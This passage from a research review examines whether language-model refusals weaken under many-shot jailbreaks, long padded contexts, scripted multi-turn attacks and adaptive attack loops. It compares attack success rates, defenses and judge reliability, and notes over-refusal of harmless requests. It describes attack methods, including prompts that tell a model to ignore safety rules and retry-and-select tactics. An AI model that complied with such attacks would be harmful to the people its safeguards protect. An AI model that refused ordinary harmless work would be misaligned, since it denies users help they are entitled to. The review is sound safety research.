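In the invented case below, $P^+$ is twice $P^-$ and $\kappa$ is 1, so every example doubles the odds. The columns differ only in the prior.

| Examples | Complying task, prior of 1 in 1,000 | Complying task, prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 97% |

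If training made the complying task a thousand times less likely at the outset, the attacker would need only ten more examples. Lasting protection would require changing how the model updates on the examples, so that $P^+/P^-$ or $\kappa$ fell.

Arora and colleagues tested this on small models that they trained from scratch on artificial text, generated in equal amounts by five random processes with different statistical patterns. They then trained the models further on one process to suppress the other four, and checked whether examples of a suppressed pattern would bring it back. After light further training, the examples did bring it back. That training had strongly reduced the priors of the suppressed patterns but left what the models had learned about them largely intact. Heavier training could suppress the patterns permanently, but larger models needed more of it. Training that contrasts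 preferred with rejected text changed more of what the models had learned about each pattern, including the favored one.

They also compared the public versions of Llama 3.1 8B from before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. According to the fitted curves, this training lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior, but with enough examples the probability of the harmful task still approached its maximum. This fits what Anil and colleagues found with Claude, where training lowered the initial chance of a harmful reply but more examples still raised it.

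The Bayesian formula describes the data about as well as its rivals. Across seven instruction-trained models, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. It did better at forecasting. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points from the artificial-text models, the Bayesian formula's error on the rest was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian reading but do not claim to have proved that language models learn this way.

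### Is it the examples or the length?

Length alone doesn't explain the failures, because the topics of the examples also matter. When Anil and colleagues put examples about discrimination before requests about deception, the prompt didn't get the model to comply. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. A model might behave this way if it were inferring what kind of assistant it should be, because varied examples suggest an assistant that answers anything, while examples on one topic suggest a narrower exception.

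Kim and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They filled the contexts of six open models with up to about 128,000 tokens of text, then asked 50 clearly harmful questions, chosen because models refused them when asked without examples. The fillers were harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, an equal mixture of the two, essays by Paul Graham, and Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text. They ran each condition five times, each time with the examples in a different order.

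In most of these tests, the prompt also opened with an instruction to ignore safety rules. The table gives attack success rates for three of the models with that instruction and a full or nearly full context.

| Filler | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 10% | 2% |
| Harmful questions and answers | 85% | 87% | 0% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 33% | 71% | 2% |
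| Half harmful, half harmless | 68% | 50% | 0% |
| Essays | 15% | 68% | 0% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 76% | 10% | 4% |
| Meaningless prose | 95% | 18% | 5% |

From results like these, Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor and content hardly matters. The results for Llama 3.1 70B partly support this. Meaningless prose raised the success rate from 3% to 95%, even though it contains no compliant assistant to imitate. But essays of the same length raised it only to 15%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful examples were almost five times as effective as meaningless prose, and for Llama 3.1 8B, no filler had much effect at full length. The effect of length therefore depends heavily on the model and the filler.

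Their best evidence that length matters comes from varying the size of the examples. With 128 harmful examples of about 250 tokens each, the success rate was 4% for both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With 128 examples about four times as long, it was 88% for Llama and 92% for Qwen. But longer examples also contain fuller harmful answers, which may be stronger evidence of what the assistant will do.

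The success rate rises and falls as the prompt gets longer. For Llama 3.1 70B with harmful examples, it rose from 3% to 49% after two examples, fell to 4% after eight, and stayed around or below that level until it jumped to 85% at 512. The instruction to ignore safety rules probably explains the early peak. It came first in the prompt, so each added example put more text between it and the final question.

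When Kim and colleagues replaced that instruction with an ordinary one to be helpful, the early peak disappeared. This is a cleaner test because only the harmful examples could then push the model towards complying. Attack success stayed at 10% or lower in all six models up to 256 examples, about half of the full context. At 512 examples it reached 92% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% for Llama 3.1 70B, 22% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 4% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The two smaller Llama models never complied.

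The jumps came as the prompts approached the longest input these models were built to read. Arora and colleagues had noticed that many models perform worse near that limit, and left the last tenth of the context window out of their analysis. A failure that appears only near the limit may have a different cause from the gradual rise that Anil and colleagues measured. Kim and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a much larger window, after switching off its safety filters. In that model, 512 different harmful examples raised the success rate from 14% to 31%, while repeating one harmless example 512 times lowered it from 13% to 3%. A long context far from the limit seems to have weakened this model's refusals only when the content encouraged compliance.

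The results for Llama 3.1 8B are hard to reconcile. Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples almost never worked on it, but in one of Ackerman and Panickssery's sets, 48 harmful examples led to inappropriate replies 44% of the time. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 63.5% with 32 examples. The three studies used different questions, examples and judges.

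The way the prompt marks the speakers may also matter. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's messages from their own. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced these with imitations, the 44% rate fell to 1%, and the rates for their two other sets of harmful questions fell from 29% and 21% to zero. The prompt's length stayed about the same, so the model apparently followed the examples more readily when they looked like its own earlier replies. Kim and colleagues labelled the speakers in plain text, which may have protected the model they tested in the same way.

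### Does the model just get worse at everything?

Models also make more mistakes on harmless tasks when the input is long. If a general loss of ability explained the weaker refusals, we would expect refusals and ordinary performance to decline together.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured both. They tested agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search to carry out multi-step tasks. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, and the researchers chose the easiest versions, which include step-by-step instructions. In most tests, they added as many as 200,000 tokens of padding. Nothing in the random padding encouraged the agent to misbehave.

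The effect of padding on refusal rates varied by model. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens after the task. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding and fewer as the padding grew. The paper's abstract gives Grok's final refusal rate as about 10%, but the results section says the rate fell by half. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

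For both models, the refusal rate alone would be misleading. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the refusals, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become more careful. Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous in this test, because it also completed far less of the harmful tasks, and its score on harmless ones fell to zero at 200,000 tokens.

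DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to showing safety erode without a loss of ability. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and completed somewhat more of the harmful tasks. Its score on harmless tasks dropped by only ten percentage points over the whole range. But near its limit of 128,000 tokens, its refusals rose sharply and its score on the harmful tasks fell back to roughly its starting level.

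In a newer study, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They mainly studied harmful aims that a model has to infer, but their control condition directly tests the effect of length. They inserted each of 100 harmful requests, word for word, at a random position in the text of old books, then asked a neutral question about the inserted material. On average, 100% of replies were safe with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000.

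Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of this decline. Its share of safe replies fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%, while the other 14 models averaged 97% at the longest setting. Six of the 15, including GPT-5.2 and both Claude models, gave no unsafe replies at 64,000 tokens. Tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens therefore did little to weaken most of these models' refusals of explicit requests.

These figures may understate the effect of length. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful request, so a model that overlooked the request in the middle of a book would also count as safe. When they hid harmless requests in the same way, one open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, found and reconstructed 95% of them without book text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens.

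Length had a larger effect when the harmful aim was only implied by information scattered through the text. The average share of safe replies fell from 55% without book text to 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Loss of ability doesn't explain this drop well, because gpt-oss-20b could still piece together 95–100% of harmless aims at the longest setting. In the condition that required the most inference, it pieced together every harmless aim at 64,000 tokens, but its share of safe replies to harmful ones fell from 86% without book text to 40%.

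The safe share fell less when the model had more room to reason before answering. With gpt-oss-120b set to low reasoning effort, it fell from 72% without book text to 12% at 64,000 tokens. At high effort it fell from 92% to 63%. In reasoning records from the smaller gpt-oss-20b, most failures at low effort came from not recognizing the assembled request as harmful, and these became much rarer as effort increased. Fu and colleagues caution that the records don't establish why the extra reasoning helped. But if the model is failing to notice the harm, the problem differs from that of a many-shot prompt, where every example is openly harmful.

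The position of the request may matter as well. Models often overlook material in the middle of a long input, but Fu and colleagues found little sign of this when they moved the pieces around. For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, Hadeliya and colleagues found that performance on harmful tasks declined faster when the padding came after the task than before it. *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark of harmful requests about long documents, suggests that a model may give too little weight to an instruction when thousands of tokens follow it, which could explain this difference. It also suggests that a document on a related subject can lead a model to draw on harmful knowledge that the document never mentions. Both suggestions come from reading individual cases.

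### What the defenses reveal about the cause

Length alone was not enough to cause the failure, because a defense can work without shortening the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot prompts with a proper reply at the end, and the rest were mostly ordinary exchanges. After training, the share of inappropriate replies at 48 examples fell from 96% to zero in the insult set and from 44% to 2% in the harmful-question set. The model still learned a harmless number task from examples as well as before. Anil and colleagues had worried that protecting a model against many-shot prompts might damage its general ability to learn from context, but the result in this small model shows that it doesn't have to.

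The training also flattened the slope, which Anil and colleagues had been unable to do. In the insult set, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made an insulting reply more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the variety of their training prompts, half of which used imitation speaker markers. Prompt length may also have mattered. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 examples and tested up to 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested up to 30.

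But a flat line over 48 examples doesn't prove that the model has stopped learning from them. In the invented Bayesian case above, the column with the lower prior barely moves for the first ten examples, then climbs just as steeply as the other. Training that only lowered the prior could therefore seem to have solved the problem until the prompt was long enough. On the harmful questions, the slope after training was still −0.011, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful replies would begin to appear at about 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times what the model could read in their setup.

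Chen and colleagues left the model unchanged and added one exchange to the prompt, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The effect depended almost entirely on its position. On Llama 3.1 8B with 32 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 63.5% without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the very end, after the attacker's question. With the refusal at the end, the rate stayed at or below 4.2% in four models even when the prompt contained 256 harmful examples. Without the refusal, the rates at 256 examples were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

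Earlier results fit this pattern. Anil and colleagues found that, with 205 examples, refusals placed before the prompt reduced the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%, while warnings before and after it reduced the rate to 2%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a defense that inserted ten refusals left the rate at 55.0%, so ten refusals elsewhere lowered it far less than one at the end.

This result is hard to explain with the simple Bayesian formula, in which the order of the examples makes no difference. If each exchange counted equally, one refusal would cancel roughly one harmful example and leave the effect of the other 255. Chen and colleagues instead compare reading harmful examples to a temporary round of training that one strong counterexample can reverse. A simpler possibility is that the model copies whatever it read last, though it doesn't do so blindly. With the same refusal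 in place, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless questions in one test, compared with 9.0% without it.

The harmful examples were still in the context when the model refused, so they hadn't destroyed its ability to refuse. A short reminder in the right place was enough to make it refuse again. In an ordinary conversation, by contrast, the earlier replies are the model's own, so if it has been refusing, each new request comes just after a refusal that acts as such a reminder.

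## Do refusals weaken over a conversation when the user follows a script?

In a scripted conversation, researchers write all the user's messages in advance and the target model produces its own replies, whereas in a many-shot prompt the attacker invents the model's earlier replies. Because the script is complete before the first reply arrives, the user can't adapt to refusals during the conversation. The script can still reflect what its writers learned beforehand.

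To find out what the context contributes, researchers can send the last message of the script twice, once at the end of the conversation and once on its own in a new one. If $q$ is that message and $H$ is everything before it, the effect of the history is

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid q, H) - \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid q, \varnothing)$$

As long as testers score one reply in each condition, the model has the same number of chances to fail in both. A positive $\Delta$ is erosion as defined earlier, and a negative $\Delta$ means the history made the model more careful.

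### One request, with and without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) made this comparison in *Automating Deception*, using 1,500 five-message scripts. Two thirds ended in a request about an illegal activity, and the rest in a request for offensive content. The table shows how often seven models gave an unsafe reply to the last message.

| Model | Illegal activities, alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, alone | Offensive content, with history |
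|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On illegal activities, the conversation history raised the failure rate of all five OpenAI models, although the small rise for GPT-5 Nano could be chance. GPT-4o Mini almost never complied with the last message alone, but complied a third of the time after four earlier exchanges, a gap too large to be chance with 1,000 scripts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the history reduced the number of failures from 13 to 2. Google's separate safety filters sometimes blocked a request before this model wrote anything, and Kumarappan and Mujoo counted those cases as refusals,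 so the filters account for part of its low failure rates.

The results for offensive content are less trustworthy. The judge had to count any reply containing quotation marks or double asterisks, which models use for bold type, as a failure unless it was a plain refusal. If a conversation led a model to format its answers differently, its score could change even though its answers were no more harmful. Kumarappan and Mujoo reviewed replies by hand and saw no material effect on the overall trends, but the drops of 8 and 11 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini are still weak evidence.

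The bar was low for illegal activities too, since any actionable detail counted. People who checked a sample agreed with the judge 98% of the time, but they used the same scoring guide.

The scripts weren't typical conversations either, because Kumarappan and Mujoo tested several approaches beforehand and kept the most effective. The 33-point rise therefore shows what a carefully chosen history can do to one model. In those early trials, they noticed more refusals when the sensitive topic was mentioned more often. They give no figures for this, but it's the opposite of what we'd expect if repetition by itself wore the models down.

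### Did the history weaken the refusal or justify the request?

The scripts opened with harmless questions, and the final request came with an innocent-sounding purpose. After several questions that fit this purpose, a model had more reason to believe it. The model might therefore have come to think the user was less likely to be a criminal, without becoming any more willing to help one.

The stated purpose can't explain the difference by itself, because the last message included it in both conditions. The history added four earlier messages that made the purpose more plausible, and the model's replies to them. Kumarappan and Mujoo suspect that GPT-4o Mini wrongly treated the final request as a legitimate continuation of the conversation. But the model may also have continued the pattern of its earlier helpful replies. Four exchanges can be enough to set such a pattern in some models. In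 Ackerman and Panickssery's insult test, four examples raised the share of inappropriate replies from 2% to 42%.

Kumarappan and Mujoo did not test a control conversation of the same length about an unrelated subject, or remove only part of the history. Either test would have helped to separate these explanations. Their result shows that the context caused the failures, but not which part of it did.

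Whether the model was wrong to believe the purpose depends on the request. An honest researcher and a dishonest user could send the same five messages, and a model that disregarded them would be less useful to the researcher. But a plausible conversation shouldn't make much difference when the information would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defense called pretext stripping, in which the safety system rechecks the last message without the rest of the conversation. Judging by the table, this would catch nearly all of GPT-4o Mini's failures on illegal activities. It would do less for GPT-5, which complied with 28.9% of those requests even when they came alone. It also wouldn't help if the danger were visible only in the earlier messages.

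### Later turns or different questions?

The medical conversations in *TAF-MED* are of that kind. The user declares a plan to self-medicate, then sends two follow-ups. A question about the usual dose of an antibiotic is ordinary on its own, but Jamil and Schmitt count a direct answer as unsafe because it advances the declared plan.

The history therefore changes which replies are safe, as well as what the model reads. A model could answer every follow-up exactly as it would in a new conversation and still fail often. Its failures would then come from not becoming more careful, rather than from erosion, in which the context makes a model more compliant. Jamil and Schmitt say their results fit this explanation, but that the test doesn't identify the cause. GPT-4o Mini may have made the reverse mistake in the scripts about illegal activities, by giving the earlier conversation too much weight.

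As the first section reported, the rate of unsafe replies to these fixed messages rose from 26.4% to 63.0%, then fell to 53.1%. Each model kept its own earlier replies in the context, and there was no condition without history. But the same kinds of question appeared at different turns, which partly separates the effect of the turn from the effect of the question.

The table's first-turn column covers all conversations, grouped by what the first message asked for. The other columns cover only conversations whose first reply was safe, grouped by the type of follow-up.

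| Kind of question | Unsafe at turn 1 | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting medicine from a pharmacy | 22.2% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Dose, frequency or duration | 21.2% | 34.3% | 40.3% |
| Alternative treatment | 37.4% | 39.8% | 42.0% |
| About a third person | not asked | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Hypothetical case | not asked | 68.6% | 51.9% |
| Educational question | not asked | 75.5% | 48.4% |
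| Comparison with other people | not asked | 79.9% | 52.8% |

Between the first and second turns, the failure rate hardly changed for questions about pharmacies and alternative treatments, but rose by 13 points for questions about doses. The highest rates at the second turn came from indirect ways of asking, which the first messages didn't use. Much of the jump from 26.4% to 63.0% therefore seems to come from the change in how the user asked.

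This comparison is inexact because conversations that had already produced one safe reply should be less prone to failure than the full set, so the risk could have risen somewhat even though the rates are similar. Jamil and Schmitt also didn't randomly assign follow-up types to medical cases.

Between the second and third turns, the rates for the four indirect types of question fell by 15 to 27 points, while those for doses and alternative treatments rose by 6 and 2 points. Across all conversations that began safely, the unsafe share fell from 53.7% to 43.3%. A change in the mix of questions doesn't explain this drop, because the third-turn mix would have produced 53.8% if each type had kept its second-turn rate. Averaged over question types, these models were safer at turn three than at turn two, whereas steady erosion would have raised the average unsafe rate.

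Some models corrected themselves after an unsafe reply, so one failure doesn't always lead to another. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 ended with a safe third one, though the user already had the information by then.

The judge is unlikely to have created the pattern. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with their final labels on 96% of replies at the first turn and 93% at each of the other two. Most of its errors were unsafe replies it missed, so the true rates of unsafe replies were probably somewhat higher.

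The models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 25.8% unsafe replies to 91.2% and 86.4%, while Grok 4.3 went from 14.8% to 25.8% and then 12.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, although Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts had barely affected the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are different models on different tasks, but a model that resists a misleading history may still fail to take a relevant one into account.

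### When refusals become more common

Refusals can also increase over a scripted conversation. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied models that refuse harmless requests because of alarming wording. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, such as a game or a translation task, with 20 requests for each. A request might sound dangerous on its own, but the scenario made it harmless.

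In this study, researchers tested four open models, judged the replies by hand, and averaged the results over the first 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of requests over the first 5 turns and 56% over all 20. Qwen2-VL, a small model that also handles images, fell from just under 40% to 27%. These running averages understate the decline, because the later figures include the early turns. From the sixth turn on, DeepSeek-R1 must have fully complied with only about 51% of requests.

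Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to replies that strayed from what the scenario called for and then stayed in the context for the next request. A refusal may be especially likely to lead to another. In Chen and colleagues' many-shot experiments, one example of a refusal at the end of the prompt restored a model's refusals.

But this wasn't really a test of a growing context, because from the second turn on the model received only the newest request and its own last four replies. The description of the scenario was gone, except for whatever those replies repeated. The model may have refused dangerous-sounding requests because it no longer had the explanation that made them harmless, rather than because it was becoming stricter. The requests also differed from turn to turn, so later ones may have sounded worse.

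Yuan and colleagues also ran a version without the earlier replies. Full compliance was generally lower, but the effect on outright refusals varied by model. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, refused far more often without the replies, by over 40 points in some cases. The other three refused about as often or slightly less. The effect of a conversation's history on refusals therefore depends on what the history contains and on the model, even when every request is harmless.

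### Are separate turns necessary?

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) condensed multi-turn attacks written by people into single messages. These often worked at least as well as the original conversations, though the researchers took the best result from several single-message versions of each conversation.

In those cases, the content of the messages was enough to make the target model fail. It can't have been drawn in step by step, because it hadn't replied to anything before it failed. A model's own replies may still matter in other cases. Ackerman and Panickssery found that example answers had more influence on Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt marked them as the model's own. But a limit on the number of turns won't stop an attack that works without any back-and-forth.

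Some evidence seems to show that each additional turn makes an attack stronger. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six messages, written by language models the researchers had trained to write them. The attacks' advantage over single-message attacks grew with the number of turns.

However, the two-turn and six-turn scripts contained different messages and pursued different sets of harmful goals. The single-message attacks had the same goals as the scripts they were compared with, but came from a different system. The longer scripts might have worked better because they were better written, or because the groups had different goals.

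In the five categories of harm where single messages had worked least often, Song and colleagues found that six-turn scripts had success rates up to 44.8 points higher. Categories chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on almost any second measurement, because some of them were low by chance. In this study too, the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. For a small DeepSeek model, the scripts succeeded 83% of the time according to one judge and 27% according to another.

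To better test the effect of the number of turns, researchers could take one conversation and send its last message after none, two or all of the earlier exchanges. The goal and the request would stay the same while the history grew.

### Long conversations without an attacker

Most of these scripts end within six turns, but the breakdown that OpenAI described in August 2025 happens after "many messages over a long period of time". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The user in this example isn't trying to get past the safeguards, so any decline would have to come from the context, chance or changes in what the user asks.

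OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later reported that an October update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, challenging conversations. In an addendum to GPT-5's safety report, OpenAI cautioned that the error rates on its new mental health tests don't represent ordinary use, because it built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly.

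For its May 2026 update, OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT could connect a request with warning signs from an earlier, separate conversation. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

Most of these figures compare a newer system with an older one, and the 95% figure describes only longer conversations. To find out whether safeguards still weaken as a conversation goes on, we'd need the same model's results on the same request early and late in a conversation. The percentage gains are also given without baselines, so they don't show how often the model still fails.

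Anthropic reports that in multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The company also uses a test that comes closer to the scripted design because it keeps the history fixed. The test gives a model part of a real conversation, which a user shared through a feedback button, to see whether the model can change course after things have gone wrong. Sending the user's last message without that history would complete the comparison, provided the message still made sense on its own.

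If long conversations change a model's behavior, the change might level off after a while. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that it does, although they studied how well models stick to a task, not whether they refuse harmful requests. In one experiment, a model had to keep to a set format and a formal tone for eight turns while the user increasingly asked for the opposite. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal.

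At every turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. They measured the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they disagree. Call it $D_t$ at turn $t$. It stayed within a fairly narrow band and did not keep growing. To estimate where it would settle, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

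$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, large divergences tend to shrink, and the expected change is zero at $D^* = -a/b$. Reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the estimated $D^*$ from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. In some cases, though, the drift resumed after a reminder.

A negative slope is weak evidence that drift levels off, because random variation alone produces one. An unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one even if the underlying trend is upward. In an invented example, divergence averages 1 at the first turn and rises by exactly 1 per turn, with independent random noise of standard deviation 3. Over ten turns, the expected fit has a slope of about −0.57 and a resting point of about 6.7, but the true average reaches 7 at the seventh turn and keeps rising.

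The measured curves are better evidence than the fitted line, and they look roughly flat. But GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test, so the measure could miss a change that affected both. The experiments were also short, whereas Salmani and Lewis followed conversations to the fifty-first reply and found fewer safe replies there than at the sixth.

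## How much does the attacker gain by learning from replies?

The scripted users in the last section sent the same messages whatever the target model replied. Most automated attacks run in a loop instead. A program, usually built around another language model, sends a message, reads the reply, gets a score from a judge and decides what to send next. It stops when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

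A loop usually succeeds more often than a single message, but that alone doesn't show that the attacker is learning, because the program also makes many more attempts. It can drop the ones that went badly and continue from the ones that went well, which helps even if it never identifies why an attempt failed.

### More attempts, selection and learning

In a hypothetical case, the attacker needs cooperative replies at three turns in a row, and each message has a one in five chance of getting one. The target model never changes and the judge makes no mistakes. The attackers in the table differ only in what they do after a refusal. For the attacker who learns, the chance at a given turn rises to two in five on the second try, three in five on the third, and so on.

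| After a refusal, the attacker | Messages needed on average | Success within ten messages |
|---|---|---|
| starts a new conversation | 155 | 5% |
| deletes the refused exchange and tries that turn again | 15 | 32% |
| does the same, but also learns from the refusal | 7.5 | 94% |

An attacker who retries from the same point needs a tenth as many messages on average as one who starts over, even though both write their messages the same way. Learning from replies halves that number again. With a limit of ten messages, learning matters more than retrying, because retrying raises the success rate from 5% to 32% and learning raises it from 32% to 94%. Someone who compared the learning attacker only with the one who starts over might credit the whole rise from 5% to 94% to learning.

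Selection of this kind is a minimal form of adaptation by the definition in the first section, because the reply determines what the attacker sends next. The attacker needs only a single score for each reply, and the messages themselves never improve. An attacker who makes several independent attempts and reports the best one is only resampling.

Selection can also change the target model's behavior. Once the attacker deletes the refused exchanges, the context contains only turns in which the model complied. Chen and colleagues found that a recent refusal can make the next one more likely, so removing refusals may well make later ones less likely. That would be erosion, even though the attacker's selection caused it.

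### Five attacks under the same rules

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts. A strategy sets the general course of the conversation, and a message writer turns it into messages. A judge scores the replies. A revision rule rewrites messages that failed, and a controller decides whether to go on, retry, return to an earlier turn or stop. Leaving out revision, and in the notation of the first section, the attacker's side of one turn runs as follows:

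$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t})$$

$$e_t = E(r_t, x), \qquad a_t = C(H_t, e_t)$$

The message writer $G$ uses the strategy $\pi$, the harmful goal $x$, the conversation so far and the earlier scores $e_{<t}$. The judge $E$ scores the new reply, and the controller $C$ chooses the next action $a_t$. A reply can therefore influence the attack by changing what the writer produces or what the controller does. Learning about the target model would mostly show up in the writer and the revision rule, while the controller handles extra attempts and selection.

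In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used 159 harmful goals and four target models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3. They tested the attacks under two budgets. The larger budget gave each attack its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target model, while the smaller one allowed ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. They scored the attacks once using each attack's own judge and once by requiring three judges to agree.

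The table gives success rates averaged over the four target models.

| Attack | When it writes its messages | Larger budget, own judge | Smaller budget, own judge | Larger budget, three judges | Smaller budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | during the conversation | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| XTeaming | during the conversation | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| CoA | beforehand | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
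| FITD | beforehand | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| ActorBreaker | beforehand | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

CoA and FITD lead when each attack has its original budget and its own judge. Under the strictest conditions, they fall to third and fourth, and Crescendo rises from fourth to first.

### What the smaller budget took away

Against GPT-4o, the smaller budget cut ActorBreaker's success rate from 64.8% to 30.8%, while Crescendo's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. Crescendo's rise was eight goals out of 159. The two settings were separate runs of a random process, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and it's no reason to think fewer attempts helped.

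ActorBreaker's loss of 54 goals is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacks that lost the most goals rely on searching widely. ActorBreaker and XTeaming can drop one approach and start another, and CoA can repeatedly return to an earlier turn. Much of their success with the larger budget therefore came from being able to try more conversations.

It's harder to say how the smaller budget affected learning. An attacker with ten exchanges can still read each reply and revise after each refusal, but has fewer replies to learn from. The limits on exchanges and retries and the ban on restarts also took effect together, so any of them could explain a drop. Crescendo's result held steady, so whatever that attack gains by reading replies, it gains within about ten exchanges.

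All five attacks used feedback. Even those that plan their messages beforehand use the replies to decide when to retry, and then change the planned message according to their revision rules. Comparing the five attacks therefore can't show how much feedback helps the attacker in total.

### An attacker can learn to please the judge

FITD's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% (138 goals) to 17.6% (28 goals) when all three judges had to agree. Some drop is expected even if every reported success is real, because judges also miss real successes. If the two additional judges each independently caught 90% of them, both would confirm 81%. For Crescendo against GPT-4o, the three judges agreed on 87% of the successes its own judge had reported, but for FITD they agreed on only 20%.

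The judge in a loop gives the final verdict, and its scores also steer the attack. If it wrongly scores a harmless reply as a success, a program that selects or revises by score will tend to find more replies of that kind. The program may be learning from feedback, but it is partly learning where the judge makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this when CoA's judge reported less than half the success rate for FITD that FITD's own judge did. Both judges are lenient and usually gave similar results on the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge built for one attack may be overfitted to it.

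A lenient judge can also make an attack look less effective once stricter judges check the results. A program that stops at the first reported success never makes its remaining attempts, some of which might have produced a real success. FITD might do better if a stricter judge guided it from the start.

The larger budget also looks less valuable under strict scoring. CoA gained about 20 percentage points from it on average when scored by its own judge, but only 6 points when all three judges had to agree. XTeaming still gained 16 points and ActorBreaker 17 under the three-judge requirement.

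### Better messages or better use of replies?

To find out which parts matter, Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks, one at a time. Replacing its message writer lowered the success rate substantially, while changing the revision rule or the controller mattered less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and XTeaming, which both write each message during the conversation, may have done well because they make better use of the target model's replies.

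The averages are compatible with this. With the smaller budget and three judges, the two attacks that write as they go succeeded on 47% of goals, and the three that plan ahead succeeded on 23%. But the writers also came from different research groups and had different instructions, and some may simply write more effective messages. To isolate the effect of seeing replies, researchers would have to run the same writer with and without them.

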